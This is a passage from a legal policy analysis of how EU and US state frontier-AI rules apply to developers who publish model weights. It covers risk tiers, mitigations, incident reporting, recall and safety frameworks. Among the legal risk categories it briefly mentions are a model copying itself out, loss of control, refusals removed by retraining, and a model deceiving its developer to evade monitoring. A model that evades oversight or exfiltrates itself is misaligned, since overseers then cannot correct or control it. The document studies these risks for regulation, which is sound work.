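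To make this determination, a signatory first identifies the risks, which must include four that the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then compares the evidence with the tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for errors in testing, improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, and people circumventing or disabling the safeguards.

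Other parts of the code make it hard to rely on refusals when the weights will be public. Evaluators must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. When the decision depends on safeguards, they must test whether those safeguards withstand hostile retraining. For risk assessment, "the model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, a signatory publishing a capable model would have to show that it is acceptable without them, perhaps because it lacks the dangerous knowledge or adds little to what is already available.

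The code does not prohibit open weights or set a limit on acceptable risk. Each signatory writes its own risk criteria, justifies them in its framework and gives that framework to the AI Office. Two companies with similar models could therefore reach different decisions while both following the procedure.

A developer that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later needs to make its Commitment 4 decision again. The Act counts only a model's first supply in the EU as "placing on the market", and the code requires a full risk assessment before that supply. GLM-5.3, for example, could have been placed on the EU market before Z.ai published the weights, which was the last stage of its release. But Commitment 4 also applies to "making available", which the Act defines to include any commercial supply, free or paid. Publishing the weights is a new supply with a different risk, and the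 earlier decision may have relied on filters that won't apply to it.

The deadline for updating the report in that case is less certain. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update it before release if a "deliberate change to a model" triggers the update and the developer puts that change on the market. Otherwise it has a reasonable time. Publishing the same weights arguably changes only how the model is distributed, so the later deadline may apply. Updating the report before publication is safer, because Commitment 4 already requires the developer to make the underlying judgement by then.

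### Mitigations in the weights and on the server

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations throughout the lifecycle. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples, and publication affects them differently.

| Example | Where it works | What happens after download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | In the weights | It lasts, although holders can supply missing knowledge |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | On the server | It covers only services whose operator runs the filter |
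| Training the model to refuse requests | In the weights | Holders can undo it |
| Staging access, for example by withholding the weights at first | In the developer's release decisions | It ends for the published version |
| Offering risk-reduction tools to others | Wherever others adopt them | It can continue, but only with their cooperation |
| Proving quantitative safety guarantees | Depends on the guarantee | It covers altered copies only if the proof allows for alteration |
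| Identifying AI agents and monitoring incidents among them | In the systems where agents interact | It works partly, if operators take part |
| Other new methods, such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect | In the weights or on the server | A holder can ignore or remove them |

Data filtering is the only mitigation that is both built into the weights and reasonably hard to remove. Readers therefore can't tell from a report's list of mitigations how much protection a published model has unless they know where each one operates.

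The code requires mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as hostile retraining, taking into account how the model is released. A filter that is enough for a hosted model may not be enough for an open-weight one, so the requirement is stricter for published weights even though it applies to all signatories.

If "entire model lifecycle" in the commitment means that signatories must keep the risk acceptable while people use the model, the duty depends on control of the weights for published copies. If the reference to release strategy means that the developer must choose durable protections in advance, the commitment mostly supports the release condition in Commitment 4. A developer whose judgement was sound would then have complied even if the protections later failed.

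The table uses the first reading because the second gives the lifecycle wording almost no effect after publication. The same reasoning applies to the duty to mitigate in Article 55(1)(b), which expressly covers risks from use. The Commission says measures under that article should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate", so a provider could argue that demanding action on copies it can't reach is disproportionate. As with feasibility wording, this possible defence does not change the duty's class.

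### When the duty to protect the weights ends

Under Commitment 6 of the code, signatories protect a model's weights until the weights become "publicly available for download" or the signatory securely deletes them. This control qualifier means that a developer can finish the duty before release.

Until then, signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. Under the code, such a group is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to one million euros. Signatories must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the files, limit access, check staff, and isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out.

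Publishing one version of a model doesn't exempt the developer from protecting the others. The code distinguishes between versions, so if a company publishes a safeguarded version and privately keeps one that doesn't refuse requests for testing, it still needs to protect the private version's weights. The same would be true of a larger model used to produce the published one, if the larger model has systemic risk.

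The code also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. One company's open release can therefore end another company's duty to protect an older hosted model. Open-weight models trail hosted ones by so little time that this could happen within months of a hosted launch. The code does not provide a test for whether a model that is weaker overall but better at cyberattacks counts as "inferior".

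Article 55(1)(d) has no such end date. It requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and a recital (part of the Act's introductory reasoning) extends this across the lifecycle "if appropriate". A provider that hasn't signed the code can't simply invoke the code's clause on publication, but a demand to keep public files secret would be hard to defend. Protecting the developer's own servers and download page remains useful, so that nobody can replace the official weights with altered ones.

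### Reports and serious incidents

Under Commitment 7, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they place it on the market. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what it can do in its setting) have not changed. A developer that has published a model's weights may still have to update its report, because new tools can give unchanged weights new uses, and the code lists access to additional tools among the changes that call for an update. The developer can follow such changes from public evidence.

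Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Signatories have to send an initial report within a number of days that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

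The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is also enough to require a report. A developer may find evidence of a hosted model's involvement in its own logs, but it may not learn that a downloaded copy was involved until the police or a journalist identifies the model. A report within two days of learning this is still on time. The developer can therefore meet the deadline, but the AI Office could learn of an incident months after it happened.

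To find incidents, signatories have to consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and companies that modify the model how to report problems. The mention of these companies suggests that the duty can cover incidents involving modified copies. The code requires a signatory to provide the listed information only to the best of its knowledge, and a report can record what is missing. The report should eventually include an analysis of the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, so a developer without the logs may have to record that it doesn't have them.

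After the first report, signatories send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the documentation for at least five years. An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. This does not require every faulty copy to disappear. For an open-weight model, corrected weights, a public warning and a new risk assessment could be enough, although the AI Office might disagree if the published fix did little to reduce the danger. The developer would then have to keep sending reports at least every four weeks about copies that it can't change.

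### What the Commission could recall

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. This power isn't limited to systemic-risk models. The Commission may also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

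The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Under *Article 3*, withdrawal is a measure meant to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is meant to get a system back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable its use. It is reasonable to apply these definitions to models, but not certain that they apply.

A provider can carry out part of a restriction or withdrawal by closing its hosted service in the EU, taking down its own download page and asking other sites to remove the files. The Commission's request under Article 93 goes to the provider, and the guidelines state that a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider. The Commission would therefore need a different legal basis to order a site such as Hugging Face to delete a model that another company uploaded.

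Recall is harder, because the developer can't take back or disable downloaded files. But the definition of recall refers to measures "aiming to achieve" a result, so a provider could argue that it only has to make a serious attempt by notifying known users, publishing a warning, asking hosting companies to stop offering the model and telling everyone to delete it. On this reading, a provider can comply with a recall request even if most copies stay in use.

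Article 93 lists recall separately from withdrawal, which is a good argument that recall should involve more than ending supply. If the Commission required copies to go out of service, a provider of downloadable weights could not comply, and the power would be fully effective only for hosted services. The Commission has described the power as "recalling the model from the market", which doesn't settle whether copies must go out of service.

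Licence terms give a provider some legal control over how its model is used, but the open-source exemption limits those terms. To qualify, a licence must guarantee that the provider won't use its intellectual property rights to restrict use, apart from limited conditions such as proportionate safety terms. The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so their developers could reserve the right to end the licence after a recall and then sue businesses that kept using the model. The risk of a lawsuit might matter a good deal to a bank or hospital, but it would make little difference to an anonymous attacker.

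For these reasons the table classifies recall under Commitment 4 as control-dependent, and the same classification fits a recall request under Article 93. A provider should expect to be able to stop its own supply and to document its attempts to reach everyone else. It shouldn't promise the AI Office that a recall will remove the model from use.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a downloaded model becomes the provider of the result. According to the Commission, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

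For Llama 3.1 405B, a modification would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels at present.

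A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties for the modified model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification and the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The original provider keeps its duties for its own model, so the guidelines make a second company responsible without relieving the first.

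Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original, so a person who does it would not become a provider under the computing test. The Commission calls that threshold only indicative, so they might still become a provider under the broader test if the removal significantly changes the systemic risk. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

The Commission says it chose such a high figure because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications on that scale will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the code requires signatories to test safeguards against retraining. When deciding whether to publish the weights, the original provider should therefore account for others removing the safeguards, since the law may not treat anyone else as responsible for them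 afterwards.

Control of the weights also matters in deciding who modified a model. The Commission says in a footnote that it is a potentially important factor, and gives the example of a customer who retrains a model through the developer's API. The customer chooses the training data, but the developer still holds the weights and could count as the modifier. A company that downloads the weights and retrains the model on its own machines has a much weaker case for saying that the original developer modified it. When the original developer does modify a model, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, not as a new model.

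### Signing the code, and enforcement

Meta, which publishes some open-weight models, refused to sign the code in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported. A company that refuses has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. The Commission expects providers that don't follow the code to report their own measures and explain why these are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code line by line. These providers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments under the code, and it may reduce a fine in light of those commitments.

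Signing the code also benefits an open-weight developer because the code contains provisions that the articles lack, such as that weight protection ends on publication and what counts as a resolved incident. A company that does not sign can propose the same limits, but it has to persuade the Commission that they are adequate. In return, a signatory accepts the explicit release condition in Commitment 4 and the mention of recall, which Article 55 does not contain.

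Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force a few days earlier. It left the open-source exemption (Article 53) and the recall power (Article 93) unchanged, according to the Commission's consolidated text.

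The guidelines make one allowance for duties that a provider can no longer perform. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, where this isn't possible for past actions, but they must disclose and justify the omission in their copyright policy and training summary. This shows that the Commission will accept impossibility as a reason in at least one setting, but the allowance concerns older models and the content of their training. The guidelines have no equivalent for a provider that can't mitigate or recall copies of a model it chose to publish after the rules applied.

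## Sorting the US state frontier AI laws

US state laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. A developer can do both without controlling the copies of its model in use, so one that publishes its weights can still meet almost all of these requirements. Earlier drafts required more. California's legislators argued over developer control in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in the law he signed a year later. Their changes to the text explain much of how the state laws now treat open weights.

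### SB 1047 and the full shutdown

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A late version would have required developers to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training such a model. Without a definition of "full shutdown", this duty would have worked like the invented shutdown clause and ruled out open weights for every model the bill covered, because no developer can undertake before training to switch off copies on other people's machines.

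Amendments in 2024 narrowed the duty by defining "full shutdown". A marked-up draft from the California Legislature shows the words "as defined" newly inserted after the term. The definition covered stopping the model's training and stopping the copies and altered versions that the developer controlled. Because of this control qualifier, a developer that published its weights could have complied by keeping the ability to halt its own training runs and shut down its own servers, even if downloaded copies kept running.

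The bill's release rules would still have affected open weights. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill for a hearing that July, also summarises the earlier one. Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer of open weights would have had to meet this release condition without relying on filters or bans.

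One earlier draft also accounted for modifications after training, exempting developers from some duties if they could give reasonable assurance that a model would have no hazardous capability even when modified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* records a proposal to remove that exemption.

In the version that the law firm Foley & Lardner summarised, the duty to report incidents within 72 hours covered altered versions of a model only if they were within the developer's control. The reportable events listed by the legal blog Inside Global Tech included theft, escape or inadvertent release of the weights, critical failures of the developer's controls, and unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm, but not deliberate publication of the weights.

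The spring 2024 version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, could have covered efficient open-weight models. It also applied to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one above the 10^26 threshold. Legislators later replaced that performance test with the cost threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be equally dangerous. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics had also called the shutdown duty infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

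### How SB 53 lost its control qualifier

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a narrower transparency measure. The July 2025 text required a large developer to publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, but only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer".

The Assembly committee proposed amending that item so that a developer would also have to disclose whether it could promptly shut down copies of models that it owned and controlled. The committee left out open-weight models, reasoning that their developers do not control them and cannot fully shut them down "under any circumstance". It stressed that the amendment required only disclosure, not a shutdown capability.

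The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), contains neither the qualifier nor the disclosure. It requires a large frontier developer to describe, for all of its frontier models, how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". In September the same committee published a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which lists the changes made to address opposition. The list includes simplified disclosure requirements but gives no specific reason for dropping the words about control.

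| Text | Shutdown | Incidents | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as amended in 2024 | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | Report within 72 hours, including for altered versions the developer controls | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | No duty | Describe monitoring and response for models the developer controls | All general models of a developer that has trained one above 10^26 operations, unless it justifies excluding some |
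| SB 53, July committee amendments | Disclose whether it can shut down copies it owns and controls | Same as the July text | Same, with a revenue threshold |
| SB 53 as enacted | No duty | Describe identification and response for every frontier model | Only models that are themselves above 10^26 operations |

Deleting the qualifier removed an exemption for open weights. Under the July text, a developer could leave incident response out of its protocol for a model it had published. Now it must describe an approach to incident response for that model too. The developer chooses the approach, so it does not have to gain control over the copies.

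Another late change made the deletion matter more. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The enacted text adds "comply with", and a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer must therefore cover its published models in the framework and follow the framework's commitments for them.

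Dropping the shutdown disclosure benefits developers. Under the committee's amendment, the public would have learnt which companies could stop their own models quickly. The enacted law does not require a developer to disclose whether it can quickly stop a model it hosts, or that it cannot do so for a model whose weights it has published.

Deleting the qualifier has little practical effect for now, because the final bill also stopped covering models below the computing threshold. The July text would have covered a smaller model such as gpt-oss-120b if its developer had trained any model above 10^26 operations, though the developer could have explained why the smaller model posed no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law does not cover gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with computing well below the threshold. The deletion will start to matter when a company with enough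 revenue publishes the weights of a model above the threshold.

### The ten topics of a framework

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code lists ten topics that a framework must address. The table classifies each topic by the minimum a developer must do if it describes its practice truthfully. A topic can fall into a different class if the developer promises more.

| Topic | Class | Reason |
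|---|---|---|
| 1. Using national, international and industry standards | Continuing obligation without control | Needs staff and documents |
| 2. Setting and assessing capability thresholds | Continuing obligation without control | The developer tests its own copy |
| 3. Applying mitigations | Release-time obligation, on the better reading | The developer can apply them before release |
| 4. Reviewing mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Release-time obligation | The review comes before the decision, and the act sets no acceptable level of risk |
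| 5. Using outside assessors | Continuing obligation without control | They can test the developer's copy |
| 6. Updating the framework | Continuing obligation without control | Needs staff and records |
| 7. Securing unreleased weights | Release-time obligation, with a control qualifier | Ends when the developer publishes the weights |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Continuing obligation without control, on the better reading | Public reports, warnings and corrected versions are enough |
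| 9. Governing the process internally | Continuing obligation without control | Concerns the company's own organisation |
| 10. Managing risk from internal use | Control-dependent obligation, with a control qualifier | Covers only models the developer itself uses |

California's mitigation topic belongs in a different class from its EU counterpart because the EU code requires mitigations along the "entire model lifecycle", while California's act mentions only mitigations based on the results of the developer's capability assessments. A developer can apply these before it publishes the weights, by filtering training data or strengthening safeguards. The act could also be read as calling for mitigation when a test after release gives a bad result, which would be impossible for downloaded copies.

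The act requires the developer to consider before deployment whether its mitigations are adequate. This review is not itself a release condition, because the act does not define "adequate" or forbid release after an unfavourable review. But if the developer's framework says it will not deploy a model above a certain threshold without sufficient safeguards, the duty to comply with the framework makes that commitment an enforceable release condition.

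The cybersecurity topic covers "unreleased model weights", so publishing the weights of one version ends the duty only for that version, as under the EU code.

To manage the risk of internal use, a developer must be able to see, change and stop the copies in use, including when a model tries to get around oversight. This obligation is therefore control-dependent under the test. The developer always has that ability, because internal use means the developer itself runs the model.

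### Deployment and the transparency report

Under the act, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Publishing weights fits this definition even better than offering a chatbot, since people who download weights can copy and modify them. Sending the weights to a third party mainly so that it can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

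Before or at deployment, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under the framework. A model card published with the weights satisfies these duties if it contains the required information.

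The reporting duty has a gap when a developer releases a model in stages. Suppose a developer offers a frontier model on its own servers in March and publishes the same weights in June. The June release is a deployment, but the model is neither new nor substantially modified, so the developer is not clearly required to issue a second report. In its March report, the developer may have estimated a low risk because of filters that the downloaded copies lack. The framework may still fill part of the gap, because the review before a decision to deploy should also cover the June decision.

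The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that tested a model only with its refusals in place, then told the public that the open weights could not help anyone make a weapon, would struggle to defend that claim. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This duty lasts as long as the developer keeps talking about the model, but the developer can meet it without controlling the weights, by being honest and having evidence for its claims.

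### Incidents and internal-use summaries

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As under the EU code, both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer can meet them without controlling copies of its model.

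A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use. None of this requires logs of what a user typed, which the fuller reports under the EU code may require. A California developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

The act defines four types of incident, and two of them hardly fit published weights.

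| Incident type | Does it fit a model with published weights? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of the weights that causes death or injury | Hardly. Anyone may download the files, and an open licence permits changes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Yes, including harm done with a downloaded copy |
| Loss of control of the model that causes death or injury | Yes, if whoever runs the copy loses control of it |
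| A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardly. The developer has no controls or monitoring on a downloaded copy |

The first type could still apply where a licence forbids certain modifications. The fourth still applies to copies the developer runs itself, such as research versions. The developer must report a copy that deceives the developer's own monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it has nothing to report if a downloaded copy deceives the business running it and nobody is harmed.

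Harm from a catastrophic risk is the type most likely to involve a downloaded copy. Under the act, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than one billion dollars in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The developer's "deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the risk. Deployment includes letting others copy the model, so a developer cannot disclaim responsibility for an attack merely because the attacker used a downloaded copy.

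The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore exclude a danger because textbooks or websites already give similar information, but not because another open-weight model does.

Any requirement to search for incidents comes only from the developer's own framework, where it describes how it identifies them. A developer that commits only to reading the reports it receives may never discover the misuse of a downloaded copy, and the deadlines would then never start. The Office of Emergency Services also takes reports from the public, so a hosting company or a victim can notify the state directly.

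As under the EU rules, a person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model usually takes on none of these duties, because a frontier developer is defined as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

Large frontier developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries depend on the developer's own tests and records. A company that uses a model internally for months before publishing its weights could tell the state about a danger before anyone can download them.

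### California's other duties, and the count

| Provision | Duty | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22757.12(b) | Review the framework yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | Continuing obligation without control |
| Section 22757.12(c) | Publish a transparency report | Release-time obligation |
| Section 22757.12(d) | Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Continuing obligation without control |
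| Section 22757.12(e) | Make no materially false or misleading statements | Continuing obligation without control |
| Section 22757.12(f) | Keep redacted information for five years | Continuing obligation without control |
| Section 22757.13(c) | Report critical safety incidents | Continuing obligation without control |
| Labor Code, section 1107.1 | Protect and inform employees who report dangers | Continuing obligation without control |

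The act's protection for employees is broader than the rest of the act. It covers risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, with no computing threshold for the model itself. An employee who assesses such risks could report that a smaller open-weight release posed a catastrophic danger and be protected, even though the company owed no transparency report on that model.

The count below includes what Illinois adds to the Californian pattern. It excludes the general duty to comply with a framework, because how that duty is classified depends on what the developer has promised.

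| Class | Ten framework topics | Other Californian duties | Added in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time obligation | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continuing obligation without control | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Control-dependent obligation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Release condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Of the duties counted, only the one on internal use depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. Splitting the clauses differently would change the totals, but no Californian duty requires a developer to change or stop a copy on somebody else's machine.

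### Complying with one's own description

A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights might write in its framework that it cannot recall, update or disable downloaded copies. It might commit instead to warning the public after a serious incident, publishing corrected weights and asking hosting companies to replace the old ones. The law then requires it to take these steps, none of which requires control of the copies. Once it has taken them, it has complied, even if thousands of people keep running the faulty version.

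The September committee analysis supports this reading. It describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards and only requiring developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". A developer with no means of rollback can therefore explain that it has none.

A framework consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page saying that nothing can be done after release, with no account of what the developer does beforehand, would not qualify. The developer also has to describe how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy. If it cannot roll a model back, that description has to rely on something that still holds after release, such as filtered training data or evidence that the model has no dangerous ability.

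The state's attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty, might argue that "responding" to an incident means being able to stop it, and could cite the act's provision that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The drafting history is strong evidence against that reading. The governor vetoed the bill that contained a shutdown duty, and legislators then left even the shutdown disclosure out of SB 53. To accept the argument, a court would also have to add a duty that the act's text does not contain.

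Careless drafting is a larger risk for developers. Many companies wrote their frameworks with hosted models in mind. A company that says it "will restrict access" to any model that crosses a danger threshold after release can do so on its own servers. If it has published the model's weights, it breaks that promise as soon as the model crosses the threshold. The good-faith exemption covers statements, not failures to comply. A company can revise its framework if it publishes a justification, but the revision would be a poor defence for breaking the old version. Writing separate commitments for hosted and downloadable models avoids the problem.

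The act therefore gives the public an accurate account of what a developer can do, if the developer writes carefully, but doesn't require the developer to be able to do much. For open weights, it protects the public mainly before release, when the developer must publish its risk assessment and explain its decision process. After release, the act can make the developer report and repair its own files.

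### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This was a release condition, much like the one in SB 1047. The 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act into line with California's system of published frameworks and reports.

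The amended act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's 15 days. The shorter deadline doesn't require a developer to have more control over its model's weights, so the duty to report known incidents stays in the same class. The deadline is still harder for a publisher of open weights to meet, because it has no logs to search and may have to report before it can tell which version of the model someone used.

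Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* closely track California's, including the rule that unauthorised access to weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Like California's, they fit awkwardly with published weights.

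Developers in Illinois must report an incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The agency also receives regular summaries of risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

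The largest difference is an annual audit by an independent third party, which begins in 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists two smaller additions, duties to file disclosure statements and pay fees. All three obligations are continuing, but none requires the developer to keep control of the model's weights. For the audit, the developer can give the auditor access to its records, its staff and its own copy of the model.

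California's July committee amendments would also have required annual audits from 2030, with auditors checking whether a developer followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. Legislators had dropped the requirement by September. If Illinois auditors check the same things, they may be the first outsiders to notice a promise that a company cannot keep for models whose weights it has published. For example, a company that says it monitors "all deployed models" would have to show the auditor how it monitors copies that others have downloaded.

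### Federal law and open weights by December 2026

Congress had not displaced any of these laws by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The dispute is about preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. SB 53 includes a clause saying that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

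Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the executive branch has tried to weaken state AI laws without a statute. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits the state faced from xAI and the Justice Department. California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws remained in place.

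The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes closest to changing this. Like the state laws, it covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Section 9(b) would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, areas that cover most of what the state frontier laws require.

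Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November. It would create a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Under a floor, a court or agency might have to decide whether New York's 72 hours is more protective than the period Congress chooses. A state law with more duties would not necessarily be more protective for open weights if all the duties concerned paperwork.

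Support for state authority is weaker on catastrophic risk, the subject of frontier laws, than on other issues. In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association accepts that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, also told the panel Keith covered that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

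California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to meet the federal standard instead, in which case failing to meet it breaks Californian law. This option covers incident reporting only, so the framework and transparency report requirements would remain.

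Federal review before release has added a step for some developers, but no legal duty. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not released it as of a September report (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

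The review apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes this exclusion as one of the few public details of the review and argues against it. The exclusion is likely but not certain, because the article is an opinion piece and the programme's rules are secret. If he is right, the government gets an early look at hosted models, which their developers could still correct after launch, but not at open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once released.

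On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary commitment. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, a team that checks the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The list does not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. A signatory can apply all four layers to its own operations, but it cannot run deployment controls on a copy of the model that someone else holds. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so failing to run those controls would not break any law.

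## Sorting the developers' own safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework can cover models that fall below the laws' computing thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any model with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability, however much computing power its training used. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, covers only models that those laws cover. The *Preparedness Framework* could therefore cover a new model the size of gpt-oss-120b, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* would not.

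Each company chooses its own commitments, so the frameworks contain many that the laws don't impose, such as vetting customers and banning accounts. Most of these make sense only for a model that the company hosts.

### The versions in force

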